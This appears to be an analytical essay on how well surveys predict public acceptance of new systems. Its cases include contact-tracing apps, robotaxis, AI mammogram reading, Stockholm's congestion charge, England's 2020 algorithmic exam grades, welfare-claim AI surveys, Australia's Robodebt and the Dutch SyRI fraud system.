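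People who plan to install an app later often don't. In *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, a British survey from the app's first months, 13% of those who had heard of the app intended to download it but had not yet. Horvath, Banducci and colleagues (2022), in *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*, followed 2,500 adults in England and found that 41% used the app in November 2020. By March 2021, 12% of the users had stopped and 7% of the non-users had started, or about five and four of every 100 adults. If everyone who intended to download the app had done so, there would have been roughly three times as many new users, though the two samples differ.

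A German experiment suggests that many people who had not installed the country's contact tracing app had no firm objection to it. Hertie School's *How effective is Germany's Covid-19 contact tracing app?* describes research in which even small payments greatly increased downloads. A few euros would be unlikely to persuade someone who feared state surveillance, but they might be enough for someone who had been meaning to install the app for weeks.

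### Driverless cars

Polls about driverless cars might instead understate what people accept, because people say they are afraid while the cars fill up with passengers. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that in the American Automobile Association's (AAA) annual survey of US drivers, the share afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then slipped to 66% in 2024. According to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), that share fell to about 60% in 2025, while the share who would trust the car rose from 9% to 13%.

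Meanwhile, the robotaxi company Waymo has grown quickly. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator data to show that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state. That is about 357,000 rides a week.

However, high ridership doesn't show that the polls are wrong, because a taxi company needs only a small minority of the public as customers. If the average rider takes two trips a week, 357,000 weekly trips come from fewer than 180,000 people, which is under 0.5% of Californians. There may be even fewer riders, because some people ride very often. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced an invitation-only membership with a monthly fee for the people who rely on it most. Ridership could therefore double even if everyone who is afraid of the cars stays afraid.

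A poll that asks about both comfort and experience is more useful. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. As passengers, 71% expected to feel uncomfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Among the 5% who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

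These figures imply that of every 1,000 adults, about 50 had ridden in a driverless car, and 30 of those 50 did not call themselves very comfortable. Some people evidently ride despite their doubts. Another 47 or so said they were very comfortable but had never ridden, probably because most Americans had no such service nearby. Waymo operated in only 13 metropolitan areas even after expanding in September (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

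The difference between 40% and 5% doesn't prove that riding reduces fear. Bold people may try the cars first, and a passenger who had a bad ride may still be among the 60%. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after their first ride, or offer free rides to a randomly chosen group. To test the polls, they would have to count refusals among people who had a car available at a price they would normally pay.

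### AI that reads mammograms

*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a 2024 survey of 1,534 people at a clinic for patients with breast symptoms. Of these, 61% agreed to a radiologist and an AI tool reading their mammogram, but 67% disagreed with AI being the only reader. Two-thirds preferred a radiologist to review the images even if the AI was more accurate.

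*Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 88% of the women surveyed in an Italian screening programme were positive about AI, and 94% thought a radiologist should always read the images as well. Views differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes strong support in Sweden even for AI that decides on its own, whereas *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* found that most of the women interviewed wanted only radiologists to read mammograms.

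None of these studies counted how many women refused AI when a screening programme offered it, so they can't show whether stated views predict refusals. The count would also have to cover the same use of AI that the survey asked about. If a radiologist also reads every image, a low refusal rate could be compared with the 61% who agreed to that arrangement, but not with the 67% who opposed AI on its own.

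### Why Stockholm came round

In Stockholm, people's views before the congestion charge were more negative than the vote in the 2006 referendum. The referendum is the measure of acceptance here because the charge itself was compulsory. Eliasson writes that the small Green party got the trial in exchange for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. The argument that followed made opinion even more hostile.

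Polls taken late in the trial predicted the vote well. Access Magazine (2016) reports that support fell significantly between 2004 and 2005, rose to 54% in the last poll of the trial, and reached 52% in the referendum (other accounts say 53%). The magazine Corporate Knights reports that support kept rising, to 66% in 2007 and over 70% in 2013. It also cites the British transport researcher Phil Goodwin, who suggests that support for road charges may typically follow this S-shaped curve, falling as the start approaches and then gradually recovering.

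One explanation is that road charges become more acceptable as people get used to them, and Eliasson and Jonsson (2011) conclude in *The unexpected "yes"* that Stockholm supports this. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares Stockholm with two other cities. Attitudes were similar in all three before the charge, but support was much higher in Stockholm afterwards, even after accounting for other influences. A general shift in opinion across cities is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the experience changed people's minds.

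Another explanation is that the charge cost people less, or helped them more, than they had expected, as Schuitema and colleagues found. If so, raising the charge should reduce support. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Stockholm and Gothenburg rose after the charges began, then declined slightly after both cities revised their systems. Stockholm's revision included a 75% increase in the peak charge. The decline there fits this explanation, though other things also changed.

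People may also come to accept whatever is settled, because there is little point in resenting a charge that isn't going away. This would explain why support in Stockholm rose by 13 points in the year after the referendum, when residents had little left to learn about the traffic. But Gothenburg's charge, which began in 2013, was also settled, and *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support there was falling by 2016.

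Press coverage complicates all three explanations. Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues found in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* that almost half of the people they surveyed said their attitude had changed during the trial, mostly for the better. Newspaper coverage shifted from neutral to positive at the same time. Journalists may have influenced the public, or both may have reacted to the emptier roads.

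### Errors in both directions

The table compares the stated and actual shares. The figures for each country's app come from different groups of people, and only the German panel and the American poll asked the same people about both.

| Case | Stated share | Actual share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing app, France | At least 68% would install or keep it (online adults, March–April 2020) | 3% of inhabitants (September 2020) | Altmann and colleagues; Naous and colleagues |
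| Tracing app, Italy | At least 68% (as above) | About 7% of inhabitants (September 2020) | Altmann and colleagues; Naous and colleagues |
| Tracing app, Germany | At least 68% (as above) | 21% of inhabitants (September 2020) | Altmann and colleagues; Naous and colleagues |
| Tracing app, UK | At least 68% (as above) | 40% of inhabitants (September 2021) | Altmann and colleagues; Naous and colleagues |
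| Tracing app, German panel | 38% able and willing (ages 18–77, June 2020) | 36% had installed it (July 2020) | Blom and colleagues |
| Tracing app, Australia | 70% would download it (online adults, before launch in 2020) | 44% had downloaded it (other online adults, May 2020) | Dennis and colleagues |
| Driverless cars, US | 23% at least somewhat comfortable (adults, February 2026) | 5% had ridden in one (same adults) | Bishop |
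| Stockholm charge, before the trial | About a third in favour (residents) | 52% voted to keep it (2006) | Eliasson; Access Magazine |
| Stockholm charge, late in the trial | 54% in favour (region's adults, 2006) | 52% voted to keep it (2006) | Access Magazine |

People plausibly overstate both their willingness to make an effort and their dislike of the unfamiliar. Overstated willingness fits the results for the apps in France, Italy and Australia, where saying yes took a click and acting on it took more effort. It doesn't fit the German panel, whose answers were almost exactly accurate. They were asked about a specific app in the week it came out, so they had little time to lose interest and few details to imagine.

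Most of the gap between the 23% of people who say they are comfortable with driverless cars and the 5% who have ridden in one probably reflects where the cars operate, rather than another case of overstated willingness. The figures also don't show that people exaggerate their fear. Thousands of people ride every day, but none of the polls shows how many of them had said they never would.

Stockholm fits the second half of the pattern, and Britain's contact-tracing app contradicts it. For *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026) surveyed smartphone users in England and Wales eight times, starting two weeks after the app's launch. The share of supporters fell from 56% in October 2020 to 29% in December 2021. The researchers regrouped the respondents and recruited new ones, so the full decline is uncertain, but support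 had dropped to 40% by the second survey, before either change.

Part of the reason may be that people couldn't see the app's benefits, whereas Stockholm's drivers could see that the roads were clearer. Exley and colleagues cite an estimate that the app prevented about a million infections and 10,000 deaths in its first year, but people couldn't notice the infections they had avoided. In the English panel, people who saw no transparent evidence that the app worked were more likely to stop using it. Exley and colleagues themselves suggest mistrust of the government's handling of the pandemic as a reason for the decline.

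The share of smartphone users with the app stayed at around half throughout its first year, even though support for it fell. A minister who looked only at installations would have missed that fall, while one who looked only at the attitude surveys would have expected people to abandon the app.

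## Test the answers against an imposed system: exam grades in England, 2020

Students in England could not turn down the A level grades they received in August 2020, whereas phone owners could ignore a contact-tracing app. Students take A levels at about 18, and many university offers depend on the results. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had asked the public about its plans in April, so the case shows whether approval given in advance lasted once people had their results.

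### How the method set a grade

For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards the grade they thought each student would most likely have got in the exam, and a ranking of the students. Ofqual did not want to issue the teachers' grades unchanged, because that would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, and some schools were more generous than others. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

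Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out what the exam boards did next:

1. They worked out what share of the school's A level students in the subject had reached each grade or better over the previous three years.
2. They compared this year's class with the earlier ones on their GCSE results, from the exams that students take at 16. National figures then gave the share of each group that should reach each grade.
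3. They adjusted the school's past shares by the difference between the two groups.
4. They handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. They placed all students on a national scale and moved the grade boundaries until results in the subject matched a national prediction.

The third step uses this formula:

predicted share = past share + *r* × (expected share for this year's class − expected share for earlier classes)

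*r* is the proportion of students with a GCSE record in this year's class or in the earlier ones, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's example, a class has 35 students, and 6.7% of students in the earlier classes got an A*. Based on national figures, the expected share is 6.5% for this class and 5.2% for the earlier ones, and *r* is 0.89. The predicted share is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. That comes to 2.8 students, so the top three in the ranking get an A*.

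In a class of this size, the teachers' estimated grades had no influence on the result. Ofqual gave them more weight where a school had fewer than 15 students in the subject, on a measure that combined the sizes of the current and earlier classes. Students in the smallest groups received the grades their teachers had estimated.

### A strong student in a weak school

In an invented example, a school has 20 students taking A level chemistry. None of its 60 chemistry students in the past three years got an A or an A*. Amina's teachers rank her first and estimate that she will get an A. The other students resemble those in earlier classes, and everyone has GCSE results.

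| Grade | Past 60 students | This year's 20 students |
|---|---|---|
| A* or A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 6 |
| D | 21 | 7 |
| E | 12 | 4 |
| U | 3 | 1 |

Amina gets a B. Ofqual divided students nationally into ten groups by their GCSE results, and she is in the third-highest. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 23.0% of that group got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth group. Replacing a student from the fifth group with Amina therefore raises the predicted number of As in the class by only 0.16, which rounds to zero. The last step would help her only if it lowered the national boundary for an A by about a sixth of a grade.

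If 30% of the school's past students had got an A or better, a class like this would have got about six such grades, and Amina could have ranked sixth and still got one. The method also gives the lowest-ranked student a U without an exam, because one in twenty earlier students failed.

Ofqual knew that strong students in weak schools could lose out. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* quotes a letter to MPs in which Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, put the share of grades affected at about 0.2%. He said Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades to change and was relying on appeals to correct them.

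### What people said in April

Ofqual's consultation, which anyone could answer from 15 to 29 April, listed five aims for the adjustment, including giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved and protecting them from systematic disadvantage. Among respondents, 89% agreed with the aims, but only 54% agreed that an approach emphasising schools' past results was likely to be fairest for all students, and 33% disagreed.

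*Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* shows how much the answers differed between groups of respondents. The figures are percentages of those who answered each question.

| Respondents | Agreed with the aims | Agreed with relying on past results | Disagreed with relying on past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 89 | 54 | 33 |
| Students in year 11 or above | 83 | 41 | 50 |
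| Parents and carers | 88 | 59 | 24 |
| Teachers answering for themselves | 95 | 56 | 33 |
| Schools and colleges | 87 | 48 | 44 |

Students and schools disagreed even more sharply about appeals. Ofqual proposed that students should not be able to challenge their place in the ranking. Among schools and colleges, 91% agreed, while 78% of students in year 11 or above disagreed.

The written comments had raised most of the objections that people made in August. A parent pointed out that a small school's grades can vary greatly from year to year. Teachers were concerned for schools that were improving quickly, and one worried that students who would have excelled would suffer for the "poor performance of their predecessors". A university doubted that the method could deal with talented students who were outliers in their schools. One exam board supported the plan but warned that a gap between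 schools' estimates and the final results might lead to appeals, public criticism and a loss of confidence.

Some of those who agreed with the aims also had doubts. An assessment specialist called the aims "wonderful" but wasn't convinced that the outcome would be fair to everyone. A school fully endorsed them but thought they would be incredibly difficult to achieve. Both could count as supporters in the 89%.

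Ofqual answered the objections in its May decisions document, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*. It accepted that a statistical model could not reflect individuals who would have done better or worse than predicted. It kept the approach because it thought giving more weight to teachers' grades would be less fair overall. It pointed disappointed students to an extra round of exams in the autumn.

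### Four days in August

When the A level results came out on 13 August, 40% of grades were lower than schools had estimated, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. The figure is sometimes given as 40% of students, as in Walker's *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?* (2020), but that would be true only if every student with a lowered grade had one in every subject. If the lowered grades had been spread at random among students taking three A levels each, 78% of those students would have had at least one.

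The share of grades at A or above, the usual national measure, rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teachers' grades. But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and students compared their results with what their teachers expected, not with the 2019 results.

Students protested, and the government tried to save the system by widening appeals. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had already promised that students could appeal using their results in mock exams, which schools set as practice. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson phoned that evening to say that the rules did not match government policy, and Ofqual's board withdrew them that night. On Sunday the board decided to use the teachers' grades instead, and this was announced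 on Monday. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education lost his job.

Walker reports YouGov polling from around the time of the reversal. Three-quarters of Britons thought the government had handled the matter badly. Two-thirds of voters and more than 80% of teachers had confidence in grading by teachers alone. YouGov's questions differed from the ones Ofqual asked in April, so the polls can't show how many people changed their minds.

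### Taylor's explanation

Taylor told MPs on 2 September that the basic error was to think the public could ever have accepted such grades (Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). He gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A and who all reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, 200 would do badly on the day and get a B. Ofqual had to produce the same totals without an exam, so it used statistics and the teachers' rankings to decide who got the Bs.

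Suppose the ranking doesn't predict who would have had a bad day. Of the 200 students who get a B, 80%, or 160, would have got an A in the exam. Of the 800 who get an A, 20%, also 160, would have got a B. The national totals are correct, but 320 of the 1,000 grades are wrong. Taylor told the committee that roughly a third of real students were likely to be a grade above or below what they would have got in the exam.

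If all 1,000 students get an A instead, as optimistic teachers might propose, only 200 grades are wrong, and every mistake favours the student. There are 25% more As than in a normal year, which burdens universities and students in other years, who have less reason to protest. In this example, inflating grades is also more accurate for individuals. Real rankings do carry some information, so Ofqual's method would make fewer errors in practice than it does here.

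Taylor distinguished this kind of fairness from the fairness between schools and social groups that Ofqual had tried to achieve. Students had also lost the chance to influence their own result. Ministers had expected the autumn exams to make up for that, with universities holding places open until January, but schools stayed closed and the universities made no such arrangements.

His account is partly self-serving, since it moves the blame from the model Ofqual designed to the policy ministers chose. But officials had given the same warning beforehand. In March, Ofqual told ministers that adjusting estimates fairly for all students would be challenging, if not impossible, and in May a paper for ministers mentioned the risk of widespread dissatisfaction. Ofqual therefore didn't take the consultation as proof that people would accept the results, though Taylor still cited the 89% in his letter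 to MPs.

### Who replied, and to what

An unrepresentative sample can't explain the 89% agreement with the aims, because 83% of students in year 11 or above also agreed. The sample mattered more for the question about past results, where giving those students half the total weight would have cut agreement from 54% to 48%.

A random sample of students might not have given a better forecast. Only 866 students in year 11 or above answered the question about past results, out of hundreds of thousands awaiting grades. People with a particular worry are probably more likely to complete a long online consultation, so these students may have been more critical than the rest. If so, a representative survey would have found more support and given Ofqual less warning.

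A better explanation for the 89% is that respondents agreed with the aims, not with a method. Someone could agree in April that students should get the grades they would most likely have achieved and, without contradiction, be furious in August at a grade they thought too low. The method didn't yet exist when they answered, and Ofqual and the exam boards tested 11 or 12 versions, mostly during April and May. In July, Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would publish the precise details only on results days, because some schools could otherwise have worked out their grades early.

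Support fell by 35 percentage points, to 54%, between the consultation's question about aims and its question about past results, which largely the same people answered. Asking about that one concrete detail brought the answers much closer to the later reaction. But a majority still supported it, so something else must explain why the system lasted only four days.

### Before anyone knew who would lose

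In April, students could imagine that the adjustment would correct generous grading at other people's schools. Suppose that 54% of students supported relying on past results, that 40% of students then had a grade lowered, and that every supporter in that group changed their mind. If supporters were as likely as anyone else to have a grade lowered, support would fall to 32%, even if no other student changed their mind. This is a rough estimate, because the 40% refers to grades and the 54% includes parents and teachers, but it shows how a rule can lose its majority support once people know whose grades it lowered.

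The problem with this explanation is that exams also have losers whom nobody can identify in advance. Julie Swan of Ofqual told the committee that schools had challenged the marking of about 60,000 A level papers the year before. One MP said that 75% of candidates normally miss a predicted grade in at least one subject. People accept exams every year despite this disappointment, probably because students have sat the paper and can blame their own performance or bad luck. Not knowing who would lose made it easy to approve of Ofqual's method in April, but the reaction in August would not have happened if students had played a part in earning their grades.

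People other than the students who lost out also objected. Most of the voters in the YouGov polls were not waiting for a grade. Some were surely parents or grandparents, and others had read about students who had expected top grades and got a D or a U. A survey designer could have tested for this reaction in April by describing such a student and asking whether the result was acceptable.

### Faults in the model

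Huy Duong, a parent who had predicted problems with the method, argues that it was not accurate enough. In *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, he takes the error rates from Ofqual's own tests on 2019 data, which compared the model's grades with those students had earned. The model got about 35% of biology A level grades wrong and about 50% of French ones. Error rates were higher in smaller classes, and a biology class of 24 would have had about 45% of its grades wrong. Duong estimates that even an error rate of 25% would have meant 180,000 wrong A level grades.

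Ofqual preferred a looser measure. The model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A level subjects tested, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual also found that the model's exact accuracy fell in a similar range to the consistency of ordinary marking. But Ofqual's tests assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. Teachers ranking students while schools were closed will have made some mistakes, so the real error rate was probably higher.

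The exception for small classes also worked against state schools. Private schools have more small classes, so more of their students kept their teachers' optimistic grades, while large sixth-form colleges got the full adjustment. Ofqual knew about this but found no solution. Taylor argued that private schools would have had an even greater advantage without standardisation, which may be true. One MP told the committee that more than 70% of students at a college in his area had been downgraded.

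Other complaints depended on what the results were compared with. The Department for Education found that the adjustment had cut the proportion of grades at C and above by 10.42 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 points for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups in the final results were much the same as in previous years. Both claims could be right if teachers had been more generous to poorer students, because removing that generosity would lower their grades more while leaving the usual gap in place.

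These faults made the system harder to defend, and more accurate grades would have left fewer people with a grievance. But fixing the faults might not have saved the system. The strong students in weak schools accounted for about 0.2% of grades, whereas 40% of grades were below the teachers' estimates, most of them by a single grade.

### The teachers' grades as an alternative

The government could drop the calculated grades within days because it could replace them with the estimates schools had submitted in June. Students could now compare the two grades and see how much the adjustment had lowered their results. The consultation had never asked people to choose between the two. It asked only whether relying on past results was likely to be fairest, which is easier to support when the question doesn't mention a higher grade someone could have had instead.

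The promise of appeals based on mock exams made it even harder to resist using teachers' grades instead. Taylor told the committee that these appeals would probably have left 85% to 90% of students with, in effect, their teachers' grade. The rest, who had no usable mock result, would have had a grievance even harder to answer.

The system fell quickly because there was an alternative, but the teachers' grades had losers too. Some schools had estimated grades cautiously in June, and a few had deliberately matched their estimates to past results, so their students got lower grades than similar students elsewhere. One MP, David Simmonds, said he had received many more complaints about the reversal than about the original A level results. About 3,300 private candidates, who study outside a school, got an A level grade, but others had no teacher who could estimate one and had to wait for the autumn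 exams. Like the 54% in April, the two-thirds of voters who had confidence in teachers' grades were judging a system in general.

### Scotland, Ireland and the International Baccalaureate

Scotland's method relied less on schools' past results and more on teachers' estimates than England's did. Its results, published on 4 August, lowered about a quarter of the grades. Critics objected that the adjustment had hit disadvantaged communities hardest, and the Scottish government withdrew it on 11 August, two days before the English results. Taylor used this to argue that a better algorithm would not have saved Ofqual's system. Duong, who thought the Scottish method much better than the English one, would presumably reply that it was still not good enough.

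The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma is taught in schools around the world, also cancelled its exams that spring. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and schools' past results, and published them in early July. Students and parents protested, and in August it raised some of the grades. This counts against part of Taylor's explanation, because these students had produced coursework that outside examiners marked, and many of them still rejected the outcome. Having some of their own work in the calculation was evidently not enough when their school's past results could outweigh it.

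Ireland kept its standardised grades, even though about one in six was lower than the school's estimate. Like England, it had planned to use schools' past results in the model for the Leaving Certificate, its final school exam. The government removed them on 1 September, after seeing the English system collapse and six days before the results came out. Irish students could see their teachers' estimates and had a clear precedent in England for demanding them, so an available alternative doesn't make every adjustment fail.

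The Irish case is the best evidence that the design of the method mattered, and it weakens Taylor's claim that the public would never have accepted any such method. However, Ireland lowered far fewer grades than England, dropped the most disputed element before anyone had a result, and had seen which students complained elsewhere. The comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

Removing schools' records also left some students worse off. Students at schools with strong results complained that they would have done better under the original plan, and one of them took the state to court and lost.

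## Test the answers against welfare fraud and debt systems

Ofqual's consultation included some students, though they made up a small part of it. By contrast, surveys about software that checks benefit claims mostly reach people who don't claim benefits, and few claimants will ever get a letter accusing them of fraud or demanding money back.

### Claimants and everyone else

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who also compared AI and human managers, measured how far the preferences of claimants and non-claimants differ. In February 2022 they surveyed 987 American adults, a fifth of whom were claiming benefits. Respondents read that public servants take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. They rated each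 of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

Deciding a week faster changed the ratings about half as much as a rise of five percentage points in wrong rejections. The researchers conclude that people would trade 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for a week. In September 2022 they surveyed 1,462 people in the UK about Universal Credit, a benefit that public servants took four weeks to decide in the scenario, and found that respondents would trade 5 points for a week. These figures don't show how many people would accept the program. Even when it was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, British respondents slightly preferred the human, with an average rating of 45.4.

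The exchange rates also depend on how respondents read "5% more". If public servants wrongly reject 30 claims in 100, the phrase could mean 35 or 31.5, and respondents who read it the second way were rating a program with 3.5 fewer wrongful rejections per 100 claims.

Claimants rated the AI program lower than non-claimants did in every combination, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The British gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found. A national average would hide most of this difference. Only a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so the overall average is about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'.

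The researchers asked about half the respondents to answer as a member of the other group would. In the UK, they paid 3 pence for each guess within 5 points of the other group's true average. The table subtracts each group's average error from the actual gap to estimate the gap each group expected.

| Gap between non-claimants' and claimants' ratings | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 5.9 | 5.7 |
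| Gap that non-claimants expected | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gap that claimants expected | 1.1 | 4.8 |

American non-claimants expected claimants' answers to be much like their own. British non-claimants could earn money for accurate guesses, but they still predicted only about a quarter of the gap between the two groups' answers. Those who had claimed benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did no better. So asking non-claimants to imagine being claimants can't replace surveying claimants.

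Dong and colleagues also conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The UK results clearly support this, but those of the first American survey do not, because claimants there expected only a fifth of the real gap. A third survey, in December 2024, had mixed results. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs, and both groups misjudged how much the other cared about accuracy.

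In the third survey, claimants cared less than non-claimants about shorter waits, but nearly as much about wrong rejections. Halving the waiting time made a program 19 percentage points more likely to be chosen among non-claimants, but only 11 points among claimants. Careless clicking by claimants can't explain this pattern, because it would have shrunk the effects of waiting time and wrong rejections in the same proportion. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise.

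The British survey suggests that a way to contest the decision is not one of those things. Telling respondents that a claimant could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference to their ratings, although they believed it. Appeals did matter in Horvath and colleagues' experiment, but respondents there had to choose between AI systems. Respondents in the British survey were comparing an AI with a human, and an appeal to a human may add little when a human could make the decision in the first place.

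All three surveys described a program wrongly turning down a claim. The systems below mostly told people instead that they owed money or had committed fraud, sometimes years after they had spent the benefits.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depends on what they earned in it. The tax office holds records of what employers paid them. Robodebt's software divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

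If the comparison implied an overpayment, the person got a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income by a deadline. Without a sufficient answer, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains, the system assumed that the even amounts were correct and issued a debt:

alleged debt = fortnights on benefit × (benefit paid − benefit due on the averaged income)

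In an invented example, Leah earns $26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims $500 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from January to June. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, or $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, someone earning $1,000 would lose 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or $450, and be due only $50. The software therefore bills Leah for 13 × (500 − 50), or $5,850, when she owes nothing.

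Deanna Amato was in a similar position. She worked full time for the first half of the financial year, then became a student and claimed a study benefit. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) puts her alleged debt at $2,754. After she went to court, the government cut it to $1.48, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

Income averaging was bound to produce frequent errors. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who analysed government data for the official inquiry, reports that at most 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a year on any benefit studied, and under 3% on youth payments. Some of the people billed did owe money, but averaging couldn't show how much.

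Testing a forecast of the public's reaction requires a survey from before July 2015 that described averaging, and it is hard to see how one could exist. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It also found that the proposal then sent to Cabinet left averaging out and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. Its recommendations include consulting the main advocacy bodies before any such project.

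In January 2015 the minister responsible said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" because Australians would not put up with people cheating the system. He may well have been right about that, but a poll showing that people want the government to catch cheats doesn't measure how they would react to a bill for money they didn't owe.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered $751 million from about 381,000 of them. Officials could take the money without anyone's cooperation, by reducing later benefits, seizing tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts, so the 88% of people they recovered money from did not necessarily comply. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes a Melbourne mother who lost $11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning. The government's letters to Amato went to an old address,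 and she learned of the debt only after it had seized her $1,700 tax refund.

People who paid often had little choice, because disputing a debt could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. The Royal Commission wrote that the Robodebt scheme "made many people feel like criminals" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in only about 29 cases, or one for every 15,000 people eventually billed. The rulings were correct, but the government neither followed them nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. It kept the scheme for another two and a half years, even though, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Voters re-elected the government in 2016 and 2019, but an election decides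 too many things at once to show what voters thought of the benefit debts.

Lawsuits ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, a week after lawyers had filed a class action that came to cover about 648,000 people. The class action settlement also shows that silence is weak evidence of acceptance. Only 680 members, about 0.1%, filed objections to the $112 million settlement in 2021, and the judge thought that many of them hadn't meant to object. Yet after the Royal Commission published thousands of new documents, two members challenged the settlement, and the government agreed to pay far more. About 125,000 people have registered for the new compensation. Registering is easier than objecting and brings money, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but hardly any of the 125,000 had objected in 2021.

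Most of the objection was to the debts rather than to computers. The court declared a debt invalid if averaged tax data was the only evidence for it, and the debt would have been just as invalid if a clerk had calculated it by hand. About 202,000 members of the class got nothing in 2021 because officials had worked out their final debts mainly from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Their lawyers argued that the automated letters tainted these debts too, but the judge found this weak. Automation still mattered because it reduced human checking and let the government repeat one bad assumption hundreds of thousands of times.

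The Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement in June (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). It adds up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving loss, and others can ask for an individual assessment. In September the government expected to pay the compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. But the court's timetable runs to February 2027 for fixed payments and July 2028 for assessed claims.

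SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost at more than $2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in cancelled debts, so it seems to include money the government never collected. Refunds and settlements alone total about $1.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

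In March 2026 the NACC (2026), Australia's anti-corruption commission, found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear route to review. Independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation that month in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

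### SyRI

From 2014, the Dutch government used SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to link personal data from different public databases and pick out "unlikely citizen profiles" for investigation (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). The algorithm was secret. SyRI did not issue debts.

The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both raised major objections to the system, but the government introduced it anyway. Their advice was a legal judgment and did not predict how the public would react. A survey could have asked about the general idea of linking data to catch fraud, but respondents could not have judged a model that the state refused to describe.

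SyRI had no equivalent of compliance or appeals, because people can't dispute a risk score they don't know they have. The opposition came from civil rights activists, who sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

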